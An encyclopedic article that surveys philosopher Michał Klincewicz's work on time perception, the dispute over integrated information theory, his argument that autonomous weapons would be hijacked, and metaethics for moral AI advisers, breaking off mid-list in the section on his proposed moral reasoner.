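# Michał Klincewicz: career and work in philosophy of mind and AI ethics

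## Education, university posts and early work on the experience of time

Michał Klincewicz is a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and an assistant professor of computational cognitive science at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. According to his European Commission profile, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *Michal Klincewicz*, he began with a theory of how people experience time and later turned to the ethics of artificial intelligence, including AI-generated propaganda, for which he coined the word "slopaganda".

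### Degrees and posts

According to his curriculum vitae (Klincewicz, 2025), Klincewicz earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and philosophy from Pace University in New York in May 2002. He then worked as a programmer until 2009, mostly as a contractor for DSV in New Jersey, where his largest project combined several old databases and put their contents on the web. His graduate study overlapped with this work. The Graduate Center of the City University of New York awarded him an M.Phil. in philosophy in 2007 and a doctorate in May 2013. David Rosenthal supervised his dissertation, and the committee included Tony Ro, a neuroscientist in whose laboratory at City College Klincewicz could run experiments.

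He then went to the Berlin School of Mind and Brain at Humboldt University as a postdoctoral researcher, and co-organised a conference there on the conscious experience of time in September 2014. His duties at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków began in March 2015. That December, Poland's National Science Centre began funding his project "Multimodal Aspects of Time Perception", with 218,000 złoty (about 51,000 euros) over four years. The grant also paid for work on his papers in AI ethics.

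Klincewicz most likely started at Tilburg in autumn 2018, though his CV gives no starting date for the post. Most of his Kraków duties ended between June and October 2018, one of his articles from that year already lists Tilburg as his university, and the first Tilburg theses he supervised date from July 2019. In *About me*, he still lists a part-time assistant professorship in Kraków.

### The problem of the melody

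Klincewicz's dissertation, *Time, Unity, and Conscious Experience* (2013), starts from the way each moment of experience seems to flow into the next. Philosophers and psychologists usually describe the mind in terms of separate states, such as sensations and thoughts. Klincewicz calls this description atomism. It treats a stretch of experience as a series of these states, so an atomist has to explain why experience feels continuous.

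The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already offered part of the explanation, arguing that people fail to notice the gaps in their own consciousness. Someone who glances at wallpaper covered in identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe sees a few of them sharply, and the brain labels the rest as more of the same without filling them in. The usual comparison is to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever anyone looks, so a naive person assumes it is always on.

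Klincewicz accepts that this explains the gaps, but denies that it explains the sense of time passing. He gives the example of a melody. A listener who hears the notes A, B and C hears C as the end of a phrase. If the brain had only grouped the first two notes as "the sounds that just passed", C would sound the same after B-A as after A-B, and nobody could tell the two tunes apart by ear. But the earlier notes can't linger either, because then the listener would hear a chord.

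The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had used the melody against atomism. He argued that to hear a melody as that melody, one must be aware of how its notes relate to each other. This requires "co-consciousness", which means that the experiences of the different notes belong together in one consciousness over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes three positions on this point. Some philosophers hold that consciousness itself extends through time. Others confine it to the moment and conclude that we are never directly aware of change. A third group also confines it to the moment but thinks that it can still make us aware of change. Klincewicz belongs to the third group.

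Klincewicz distinguishes the timing of experiences from the timing that people experience, mainly because of illusions. In the colour phi illusion, two dots of different colours flash one after the other in different places. Viewers report a single moving dot that changes colour on the way, before the second dot has appeared. The order in which things seem to happen can therefore differ from the order in which the brain receives them, which is a problem for any theory that derives the apparent order from the order of arrival.

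### Temporal qualities

Klincewicz's own theory draws on Rosenthal, who holds that a mental state is conscious when a person is suitably aware of being in it. In Rosenthal's version, this awareness is a thought about the state, usually an unconscious one, which is why the theory is called "higher-order thought theory". A sensation of red can guide a person's behaviour even when they are unaware of having it.

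Rosenthal explains what makes a sensation one of *red* without appealing to awareness. He arranges all the colours a creature can tell apart by similarity, with red nearer to orange than to blue. The creature's colour sensations fall into a matching arrangement, a "quality space", and each sensation's position there makes it the sensation it is. The match is a homomorphism, a mapping from one set to another that preserves relations.

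Other philosophers had already extended the idea to shape. A seen shape ends where one colour meets another, so a creature that detects the edges of colours can tell shapes apart. Klincewicz treats time in the same way. Whenever a creature detects that a sound or a colour has started or stopped, it has a temporal quality, which is a mental quality that marks the onset or offset. Temporal qualities are ordered as before and after, so they lie along a single line, as numbers do. For example, an onset at 0 is closer to an offset at 2 than to an offset at 3, though Klincewicz doubts that the brain uses numbers. Duration is the distance between an onset and an offset with sufficiently similar qualities in between, so it needs no second dimension. A red dot on an equally red background has no detectable edges, so a viewer can perceive neither its shape nor how long it lasts.

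If a flute holds a C for five seconds, the quality of the pitch stays the same, but the duration quality keeps changing because the note gets further from its onset. A listener who is aware of the sensation is aware of it as being at that distance from the onset. Each snapshot therefore differs from the one before, although the sound has not changed, and the listener has a sense of passing time without any special ingredient of "flow". The past is part of present experience only as the point from which the distance is measured, so the listener does not hear past sounds alongside the present one.

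This is also his reply to Shoemaker. The relations between notes do matter, but they can all belong to one momentary perception, and awareness of that perception is enough. The reply works well for the held note but less well for the melody that prompted the objection. When the final C sounds, the relations of time are the same after A-B as after B-A, because in both cases two notes began earlier, at the same two distances in time. The tunes differ in which pitch began when. A listener can hear that difference only if the present perception includes the earlier pitches along with their times, and an atomist then has to explain why those pitches do not sound like a chord. One could say that the perception presents them as past, but that comes close to what Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, called retention, and Klincewicz complains that Husserl names the problem instead of solving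 it.

### Two predictions and two experiments

Klincewicz uses the theory to predict that each sense should register time in its own way, because temporal qualities are the edges of sounds, colours or touches. He also predicts that people should be able to perceive time without being aware of it, because mental qualities function with or without awareness.

He relies on other people's experiments for the first prediction. Harrar and Harris exposed participants for five minutes to lights and sounds a quarter of a second apart. Afterwards, a sound had to come 40 milliseconds earlier than before to seem simultaneous with a light, but judgments about lights and touches did not shift. A single mechanism that aligns all the senses would not easily explain this result. He also cites a more ambiguous finding, that people judge a sound to last longer than a light of the same length. Some researchers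 attribute this to a single internal clock that runs at different speeds for different senses.

The evidence for perception without awareness came mostly from studies of change. Fernandez-Duque and Thornton showed participants a ring of eight rectangles, then the same ring with one rectangle turned by 90 degrees, then a display in which one rectangle was white. People were slower and less accurate at reporting the white rectangle's orientation when it differed from the orientation of the rectangle that had turned. Klincewicz takes this as a sign that people can register a change without being aware of it. He notes that critics attributed the effect to a regularity in the positions that participants could have learned. Fernandez-Duque and Thornton removed the regularity and found the effect again. However, perceiving how long something lasted requires more than detecting that it changed.

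To study duration directly, Klincewicz used looming objects, which grow on the screen as if approaching the viewer's face. Earlier studies had found that looming distorts people's sense of time. In his first experiment, participants saw two objects in turn, a three-dimensional sphere rushing towards them on one side of the screen and a flat, motionless squiggle on the other, and pressed a key to say which had lasted longer. The squiggle lasted 1,000, 667 or 444 milliseconds. The sphere began at two seconds, and a program shortened it step by step until the participant started to call the squiggle longer, then lengthened it from below that point until the answer switched back. The average of four such switching points gave the duration at which the two seemed equal.

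Fifteen people took part, and eight produced usable data. A sphere shown for 764 milliseconds seemed to last as long as a squiggle shown for 1,000. Spheres shown for 456 and 253 milliseconds seemed to last as long as squiggles shown for 667 and 444, respectively. By these figures, the sphere seemed roughly 200 milliseconds longer than it was each time. Klincewicz writes the opposite, that participants judged the looming object to be shorter than it is, and he presents this as agreeing with earlier work. That conclusion contradicts the figures, though in the same passage he also refers to "a dilation of subjective time", which fits them.

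The second experiment had five participants and added spheres that would narrowly miss the face. These seemed 139 milliseconds longer than spheres on a collision course when compared with the 667-millisecond squiggle, but about 120 milliseconds shorter when compared with the 1,000-millisecond squiggle. Klincewicz reports that the second difference was not significant. He suggests that the brain uses one mechanism for durations under a second and another for longer ones. He describes a separate study that supports such a split, in which magnetic pulses to the left cerebellum made people overestimate intervals of about half a second but not of about two seconds, and pulses to part of the right prefrontal cortex had the opposite pattern. It is doubtful that the split explains his own data, because the long squiggle lasted exactly one second and the spheres that matched it in the first experiment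 lasted only about three quarters of a second. With five participants, chance is at least as good an explanation.

A more serious difficulty is that the experiments did not measure conscious experience of time and perception of time separately, though Klincewicz's dissertation abstract presents the results as showing that the two have distinct mechanisms. Both experiments collected only key presses about which object seemed to last longer, and Klincewicz himself treats such reports as a guide to awareness. Separating the two takes a second measure, and he proposed eye movements. Ro and colleagues had found that patients with damage to the parietal lobe showed a bias when they indicated with their eyes which of two squares had come first, but not when they pressed a button. Klincewicz expected looming to distort button presses but not eye movements, and left the test to future work. This expectation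 fits badly with another of his conclusions, that the looming distortion arises in perception, because a distortion in perception should affect eye movements too.

Klincewicz continued to work on the experience of time, publishing papers on time and change (2014) and on time and attention (2016). In a 2022 virtual reality study he co-authored with Magdalena Sabat and others, mental load, fatigue and simulator sickness affected people's sense of duration, but manipulating zeitgebers, the outside cues that set the body's clock, did not.

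### The dispute over integrated information theory

In 2025 Klincewicz was the first named author of an attack on integrated information theory, one of the best-known theories of consciousness. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, developed the theory from 2004 onwards. He and his colleagues begin with features that they take every experience to have, such as being specific and forming one whole, and ask what kind of physical system could have them. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain the central quantity as the information that a system's present state holds about its own past and next states, beyond what its parts account for. According to the theory, a system is conscious if it has more of this information than any other system that overlaps with it, whatever it is made of, and on some interpretations this means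 that plants are conscious.

The New York Times (2025) traced the quarrel to an experiment by the Cogitate Consortium. The group scanned the brains of 267 volunteers to compare Tononi's theory with a rival theory that consciousness arises when regions at the front of the brain broadcast information to the rest. Each theory got some predictions right and others wrong. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter objecting that the experiment had not tested the fundamental claims of Tononi's theory. According to the extract in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they thought the theory should be labelled "pseudoscience" until it is testable as a whole, not just in the components it shares with other theories.

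The commentary that followed, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025), argues that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are "untestable even in principle". It appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* on 10 March 2025 under the collective name "IIT-Concerned" and about a hundred individual names, including those of Dennett and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

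In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal that the theory accounts for consciousness in "objective, testable terms". They attributed the hostility to a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations. Others objected to the label more than to the criticism. *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective by a former student of Tononi who has also written about the theory's failures, rejects the idea that a panel of experts should settle such debates by declaration. The most recent defence, Hendren's *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory* (2026), addresses the core claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure. Hendren argues that the usual norms of scientific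 explanation need adjusting here, because we know experience immediately and infer everything else from within it. This argument may answer a philosophical objection to the identity, but it does not provide a way to test it.

Barrett and colleagues, who are friendly to the theory, offer points for both sides. In its favour, they cite an index of how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and clinicians use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues concede that the finding fits weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably its rivals too. They add that Φ, the theory's measure of the amount of consciousness, is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. So the critics are right that the theory's distinctive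 claims remain untested. The charge that these claims cannot be tested even in principle is stronger, and Barrett and colleagues treat the gaps as work still to do. If the objection is that plants cannot report whether they feel anything, it also applies to every other theory that covers creatures unable to report.

The dispute also bears on Klincewicz's early work. Barrett and colleagues say that integrated information theory is the only major theory with a developed account of why time seems to flow. That account traces the feeling to neurons connected in a one-way chain. With his theory of temporal qualities, Klincewicz tries to explain the same feeling within Rosenthal's framework. His theory is also functionalist in the broad sense, since he defines the qualities by what they enable a creature to tell apart.

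### Towards the ethics of AI

By the time of the commentary, Klincewicz had been publishing on AI ethics for ten years. According to his CV, he had worked with computers and taught computer ethics before he began. Besides his years of commercial programming, he wrote about 20,000 lines of code for experiments in Ro's laboratory. He taught Computer Ethics ten times at Baruch College in New York, to classes of about forty, and a course on ethics and the internet three times at Pace. An author's note from 2015, the year of his first article on autonomous weapons, lists moral reasoning in computers among his interests.

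Much of Klincewicz's later work is on machine ethics, the project of building computer programs that can reason about what is morally right, and on moral enhancement, which means making people morally better by technical means such as drugs, brain intervention or software. In Kraków he supervised Marta Sokólska's prize-winning master's thesis on moral enhancement in 2016, and a year later he published an article that proposed artificial intelligence as a means of moral enhancement.

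## The argument that autonomous weapons will be hacked

In 2015, while a postdoc in Berlin, Klincewicz first wrote about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human control. He wrote about them again in 2018. Both articles respond to the claim that such weapons would fight more ethically than human soldiers. He replies that outsiders would take control of the weapons.

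### Arkin's ethical governor

Klincewicz takes the strongest version of the claim from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that soldiers often break the laws of war out of fear or anger. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. A robot feels no anger, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

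Arkin's proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's control system and its weapons and can block any attack. He and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it in simulation. It stores the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement as logical conditions, some of which forbid an attack while others require one. One condition, for example, forbids attacking an identified target that is close to a cultural landmark. The program checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any applies. It also blocks the attack if no rule requires it. If the attack passes both checks, the program takes the most effective weapon and searches for the firing position that would do the least collateral damage. If the damage would still be too high for the target's military value, it tries a less effective weapon.

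Klincewicz writes that if this worked, replacing soldiers with robots might be morally required as well as permissible. But the governor can apply its conditions only if it already has the relevant facts, such as what the target is and what an attack would lead to, and he says the software "performs a bit of magic" at this point.

### The argument of 2015

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, assumes that engineers will one day supply what is missing, and argues that their success would create a new danger. The argument has six steps:

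1. A weapon can act ethically in war only if it can pick out what is relevant to its decision (the frame problem) and if its internal symbols refer to things in the world (the representation problem).
2. Any software that solves both problems will be enormously complex.
3. Complex software has bugs, and some bugs let attackers in.
4. Attackers will therefore hijack ethical autonomous weapons.
5. Hijacked weapons would do more harm than obedient, unemotional weapons would prevent.
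6. The promise of better behaviour therefore fails to justify deploying them.

Klincewicz leaves open whether it is ethical to research or develop such weapons.

He explains the frame problem with a story that Dennett told in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but fails to realise that the bomb will come out with the battery, and the bomb explodes. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next robot, R2D1, can label consequences as irrelevant and ignore them, but the bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

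A weapon that checked every consequence of firing would sit idle in the same way, and one that checked too few would be as rash as R1 and might kill civilians. Human soldiers, Klincewicz writes, "at least know when to stop thinking". He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to state the frame problem and whether it exists, but he asks sceptics to treat the story as an illustration of how far such software is from common sense.

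Dennett's robots also have an advantage that a real weapon would lack, because the word "wagon" in their program already stands for the wagon. A weapon in a city would face the representation problem, because it would have to connect its symbols to the people and objects around it, including fighters disguised as civilians.

Klincewicz says no simple algorithm could do all this. He expects a large number of search programs, each designed for one kind of situation, such as a hostage-taking or a fight in a dense forest. He cites research that found a strong correlation between complexity and bugs. His main example of a dangerous bug is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves too little memory for incoming data and the excess spills over. An attacker who has hidden commands in the excess may get the computer to run them. Klincewicz worries less about accidents. He expects engineers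 to find most of the bugs that make a weapon fire too early or too late, and thinks the remaining risk might be acceptable.

He then applies the argument to the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. One clause required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or to a loss of control to unauthorised parties. Another called for anti-tamper mechanisms and "information assurance". Klincewicz argues that meeting the robustness requirement makes the security requirement hard or impossible to meet, because only very complex software could avoid unintended attacks. However, the robustness clause already covers hijacking, so it is partly a security requirement itself. He also takes the second clause to mean that weapons should be "un-hackable", which is more than its wording requires.

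### Three replies

Defenders of Arkin could say that simple if-then rules are enough and that robots only need better computer vision. Klincewicz answers with one of Arkin's simulated missions, in which a drone meets an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. Arkin describes the drone as having already "discriminated" the convoy, and its software goes on to "assess" whether an attack is permissible. Recognising the convoy is the representation problem, and assessing the attack involves the frame problem, so Arkin assumes in this example that both are solved. This answer is convincing, and Arkin himself doubted that robots would soon be able to identify targets reliably in battle.

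Another option is to accept the complexity and improve security, with better firewalls, stricter procedures or a rule that security research must stay ahead of weapons research. Klincewicz replies that attackers can break into any computer system. He points out that militants in Iraq regularly hacked American Predator drones, and that hacking may explain the loss of an RQ-170 stealth drone. But the militants recorded the Predators' camera feeds, which is much easier than taking over the controls, and nobody knew what had happened to the RQ-170. These cases support his claim that military systems are vulnerable, but not his prediction that autonomous weapons, if deployed, "will be hacked and hijacked".

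The most radical remedy is to cut the weapon off from all communication. Klincewicz admits that this would make it difficult or impossible to hijack. He objects that nobody could then redirect the weapon when circumstances changed, so it would be useful only in stable surroundings such as a desert or the open sea. He also objects that it would be unclear who was responsible if it killed innocent people. In a note he adds that the weapon might still need satellite positioning, which hackers could exploit.

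Drones in Ukraine have since tested part of this answer. With some models, an operator picks the target and image recognition guides the drone to it after jamming has cut the radio link. A weapon can therefore be useful on a changing battlefield without a link, at least for the last stretch of an attack. But a person still chooses the target, so these drones do not show whether a weapon that chose its own targets could work without a link. The writer Joshua Foust has argued that full autonomy would protect drones from hacking, a claim that ICRAC's *A meme is born* disputes. A weapon without a link could also still be deceived. The interviewee in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* expects adversaries to stage situations that a weapon will misperceive, however good its cybersecurity.

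### The 2018 article

The 2015 argument depends on the claim that hijacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers do. In a note, Klincewicz admits that he assumes this and that it needs a more rigorous defence. He tries to provide one in *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths* (2018). He concedes that autonomous weapons are too new for anyone to calculate the risk from past performance. People in the nineteenth century were in a similar position when they wrongly predicted disaster from electricity in the home. Klincewicz thinks that comparisons with earlier weapons allow a better forecast.

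He rejects two candidates, the crossbow and the machine gun. The crossbow made most armour useless, and people wrongly predicted that it would end all wars. The machine gun caused enormous casualties in the First World War, partly because armies used outdated tactics and sent large numbers of men against fortified trenches. No modern army is likely to fight robots that way.

Nuclear missiles are a closer match, since they also deliver great force at a distance without directly endangering the user. They led to the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters a first strike by threatening an overwhelming response. On its own, this comparison favours autonomous weapons, because the doctrine contributed to half a century without war between the major nuclear powers. Klincewicz replies that autonomous weapons are unlikely to threaten all life on earth, and that under nuclear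 deterrence the nuclear powers fought through proxies or against much weaker opponents, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The weaker side in such an asymmetrical war relies on small attacks with large political effects, and looks for cheap ways to exploit complex systems. His example is 11 September 2001, when terrorists used hijacked airliners as weapons.

Klincewicz argues that autonomous weapons would give such opponents an ideal opportunity. He imagines hijackers turning them on civilians or on their owner's forces, staging an atrocity that the owner is blamed for, or threatening an attack to spread terror. He also expects the technology to reach oppressive governments, in which case people might welcome the chance to hack it. He concludes that autonomous weapons pose far greater risks than human soldiers and that deploying them is morally impermissible.

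The nuclear comparison adds little to the argument. Weak opponents have reason to attack complex systems whatever made the war unequal, so Klincewicz could have started there. His scenarios also show how bad a hijacking could be, but not how likely it is. A rare catastrophe might do less harm than the abuses soldiers commit regularly, and he offers no figures for either.

He is also inconsistent about obedience. He lists perfect obedience as an advantage of autonomous weapons, but one of his main reasons for preferring soldiers is that they can refuse an illegal order. A working ethical governor would also stop a weapon from carrying out such an order. His reason for preferring soldiers still holds if the weapon's owner can switch off the governor, and Arkin's design allows operators to override its constraints.

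### Would the argument rule out self-driving cars?

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that hacking also threatens self-driving cars and automated medical diagnosis, yet few people want to stop developing either. Most steps of Klincewicz's argument also apply to self-driving cars. A self-driving car has to pick out what matters in traffic, it runs on complex software, and a hijacker could drive it into a crowd. The argument can therefore rule out the weapons but not the cars only if the two differ in their balance of harm and benefit.

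Dombrovszki thinks this balance favours the weapons, because they would operate only in militarised zones and a failure would harm only combatants. That may be true of malfunctions, but a hijacker can choose the place and the victims, as in Klincewicz's scenarios. An autonomous weapon is also already armed, and its potential hijackers include states with professional hackers. These are good reasons to treat it as more dangerous than a car, but they do not show that it is too dangerous to use. They also apply to remotely piloted drones, which depend on a radio link throughout their missions. Klincewicz says ethical autonomous weapons are more likely to be hijacked than any other military system, but he does not compare them with existing ones.

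### Newer evidence

Developments in AI since 2018 affect several steps of the argument. In another note to the 2015 article, Klincewicz says he does not explicitly consider solutions based on machine learning. Learned systems have since replaced hand-written rules in most of AI, and large language models work through long tasks without deducing every irrelevant consequence. According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. On this view, machines built in other ways may not have the problem. The success of learned systems weakens Klincewicz's prediction that an ethical weapon would need a separate search program for every kind of situation.

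A learned system would not necessarily obey the laws of war. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, points out that the law requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians, and that the meaning of "reasonable" depends on social norms. A system trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, but nobody could be sure that it had learned the ban itself. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons may not fit laws designed around human capacities and limitations. Both works support Klincewicz's view that acting ethically in war is difficult for a machine, though neither shows that a solution must be easy to hack.

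Formal verification gives a reason to doubt the claim that all complex software has exploitable bugs. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks the proof. Such proofs can rule out memory errors, including buffer overflows like the one in Klincewicz's example, and could protect a weapon's communications and control software. But a proof covers only properties that someone can state exactly, and nobody has an exact definition of what a civilian looks like in camera images.

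AI can help attackers find and exploit the bugs that remain, which strengthens the claim that bugs will lead to hijacking. Defenders can use the same tools before they deploy a weapon, so it is uncertain which side will benefit more.

In January 2023, the Department of Defense replaced its directive with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires security measures "appropriate" to the potential consequences of interference, and systems that use AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". This wording makes security a matter of degree, which removes the contradiction Klincewicz saw in the 2012 text but does not make the weapons easier to secure. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to concerns that include security.

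Klincewicz's conclusion has had little influence on governments. He wrote in 2018 that only treaties could stop the technology from spreading and that UN sessions had produced no limits or bans. In 2023, Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* listed ten countries, including the United States, China and Russia, that had consistently resisted a binding agreement in talks since 2014. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an "Autonomous Warfare Command", which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

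It is unclear how many of the command's weapons would fall under Klincewicz's argument. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. In 2018 Klincewicz reserved the term for mobile machines that could eventually replace soldiers, excluding missile defences, stationary gun turrets and mines. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. Klincewicz presented his argument as being about short-term risks, but it applies most clearly to weapons that do not yet exist.

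## A machine that argues about morality, and the work with Lily Frank

From 2016 Klincewicz wrote about programs that would help people act morally by giving them advice, whereas Arkin had designed his governor to stop a machine from doing wrong. With Lily Frank, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, he worked out what such a program would have to assume about morality. They first collaborated on a 2013 commentary on disorders of consciousness. Two of their later papers apply metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and whether there are moral facts, to artificial intelligence.

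### Three questions for the engineer

Frank and Klincewicz (2016) argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that anyone who builds a machine to make moral judgments has to take sides in three philosophical disputes. One is whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Realists believe they do and can therefore hope for a "moral microscope", a machine that detects moral properties people miss. Anti-realists think there is nothing to detect, so they can only build a machine that forms judgments as people do. Frank and Klincewicz compare this machine to a weather model that predicts an outcome from the conditions.

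Another dispute is about what kind of mental state a moral judgment is. Cognitivists say it is a belief, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists say it is closer to an emotion or a desire, so that "stealing is wrong" expresses the speaker's hostility to stealing. In the remaining dispute, about motivation, internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without some motivation to avoid it, and externalists deny this. Psychopaths are the standard test case, because they can tell right from wrong but do not care. An internalist would say that a machine without motives, like a psychopath, makes no genuine moral judgments.

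Frank and Klincewicz suggest starting with anti-realism, cognitivism and externalism, the positions that are easiest to build. The AI techniques of the time processed symbols and sentences, which can express beliefs, but nobody knew how to program the felt quality of fear or happiness. Few philosophers hold all three positions. The nearest match is fictionalism, the view that moral claims are systematically mistaken but worth making for practical reasons. In a note, Frank and Klincewicz credit a reviewer with the obvious objection that being easy to build cannot make up for being wrong about morality.

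Large language models have since made it easier to build machines that produce fluent moral verdicts. Their engineers did not program moral beliefs into them as sentences or settle any of the three disputes. These models resemble the weather model in that they learn from what people have written. Frank and Klincewicz say that this kind of simulation is compatible with every metaethical position, so building one need not commit anyone to realism or anti-realism. But if someone offers the simulation's verdicts as advice, users need a reason to prefer them to their own judgment.

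### The microscope and the food critic

In *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, Klincewicz and Frank (2018) ask which position would make a moral adviser more dangerous. They have in mind programs that help judges sentence criminals, mediate ethical discussions in hospitals, or weigh risks and benefits in counter-terrorism.

They find realism riskier. Chemists can run an experiment to test whether a molecule has a certain property, but there is no agreed way to check a moral claim. Building a realist adviser is like building a detector for molecules without any testable theory of molecules. If it told a hospital to give a liver to one patient instead of another, against ordinary moral norms, the advice might be a moral discovery or a mistake, and the hospital could not tell which. Its designers could make it look for the most coherent overall set of moral and factual beliefs, or derive everything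 from a few basic principles, but they would have to justify that choice too.

The designers also cannot simply rely on human intuitions. Klincewicz and Frank cite an experiment in which participants chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, they preferred the gamble to 400 certain deaths. A realist machine built on such intuitions could present a bias as a moral fact.

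An anti-realist adviser would be more like an "automated food critic", with sophisticated opinions on a matter of taste. It would never claim to have found a moral fact. But diners can ignore a food critic, and users would have no reason to take the machine's view over their own. Its designers would also have to give it basic values, probably those of their own time and place, so it would mostly persuade people of what they already believed. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that anti-realism is safer but removes the reason to build a moral adviser at all. They think people who talk a problem through together are likely to reach conclusions with at least as much moral authority as the machine's.

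Both halves of this conclusion are open to doubt. If the adviser picks the wrong patient, the harm is the same whatever its designers believed about moral facts. Anti-realism reduces the risk only if users treat the advice as opinion, and Klincewicz and Frank imagine medical boards and politicians taking it seriously. The claim that an anti-realist adviser would be pointless is also too strong. People who doubt that moral facts exist can still want their values to be consistent and their decisions well informed. Klincewicz and Frank admit in a note that the machine could supply facts, such as the likely consequences of an action, and for many decisions that would be enough reason to consult it.

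### Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI

Two years before this sceptical conclusion, Klincewicz had proposed a moral adviser of his own in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016). The paper begins with the "moral lag problem", his name for everything that makes people less moral than they could or should be. Technology changes quickly, but people still have a moral psychology that favours those close to them and leaves them apathetic about the suffering of large, anonymous groups. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu consider this a threat to human survival and have called for biological moral enhancement. Others have suggested changing people's surroundings, for example with street lights that make them less aggressive.

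Savulescu and Hannah Maslen had also proposed a "moral AI" in 2015, and Klincewicz develops his own idea by criticising theirs. Their system has four modules. An environment monitor supplies morally relevant information about the user's surroundings, a prompter points out morally important situations, an adviser recommends what to do, and an observer watches how the user behaves. The user chooses from a list of values, such as justice, legality and environmental protection, and gives each a weight from 0 to 1. The system then scores each possible action on each value, from 1 for fully upholding it to −1 for fully compromising it, scales the scores by the weights, and suggests the best action. It can also adjust the weights to match what the user does.

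Klincewicz tests the design on "racist John", a white American who sees a police officer verbally abuse a Chinese person. John's parents, friends and neighbours taught him to be prejudiced against Chinese people, and he does not report the officer. Klincewicz supposes that John nevertheless cares deeply about justice and benevolence and gives both the maximum weight. The scores below are invented for illustration, and so is the detail that reporting the officer would make John miss a family dinner. Each total is the sum of the weighted scores.

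| Value | John's weight | Report the officer | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Family | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The adviser would recommend that John report the officer. Klincewicz expects him to ignore this advice, because racists typically reconcile their prejudice with their other values by "othering", or treating a difference between people as a reason why the usual rules do not apply. The other modules might make things worse. If the monitor told John that the victim was Chinese and that this was morally relevant, he would take it as a reason to keep quiet. If the prompter told him that the officer was breaking the law, he would find an excuse. Klincewicz cites a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, which the mob carried out even though police officers warned that it was breaking the law.

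Adjusting the weights automatically creates another problem. If John repeatedly stayed silent and the system cut his weights for justice and benevolence to 0.1, the total for reporting would fall to −0.06 and the total for silence would rise to 0.06. The adviser would then recommend silence. Klincewicz says John would object to the new weights because he believes he still cares about justice. The weights measure only how much each value matters to John, so they don't capture his prejudice about whom the values protect.

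Savulescu and Maslen could answer that their system allows for many different values, but not just any value, because they hold that common morality requires some objective standards. Klincewicz accepts that this saves them from relativism, but replies that a system tied to its user's values cannot play a "normative role", meaning it cannot tell people what they ought to do even when they disagree. But he goes too far in concluding that the system could not achieve even modest moral enhancement. He concedes that the extra information might change what John did if John's bias were unconscious, and many people have unconscious biases they would prefer not to have.

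### The moral reasoner

Klincewicz proposes a program that would argue with John. It would draw on machine ethics and do the following:

1. Suggest a specific action, such as reporting the officer or, if John is willing to do more than the minimum, telling the officer to stop.
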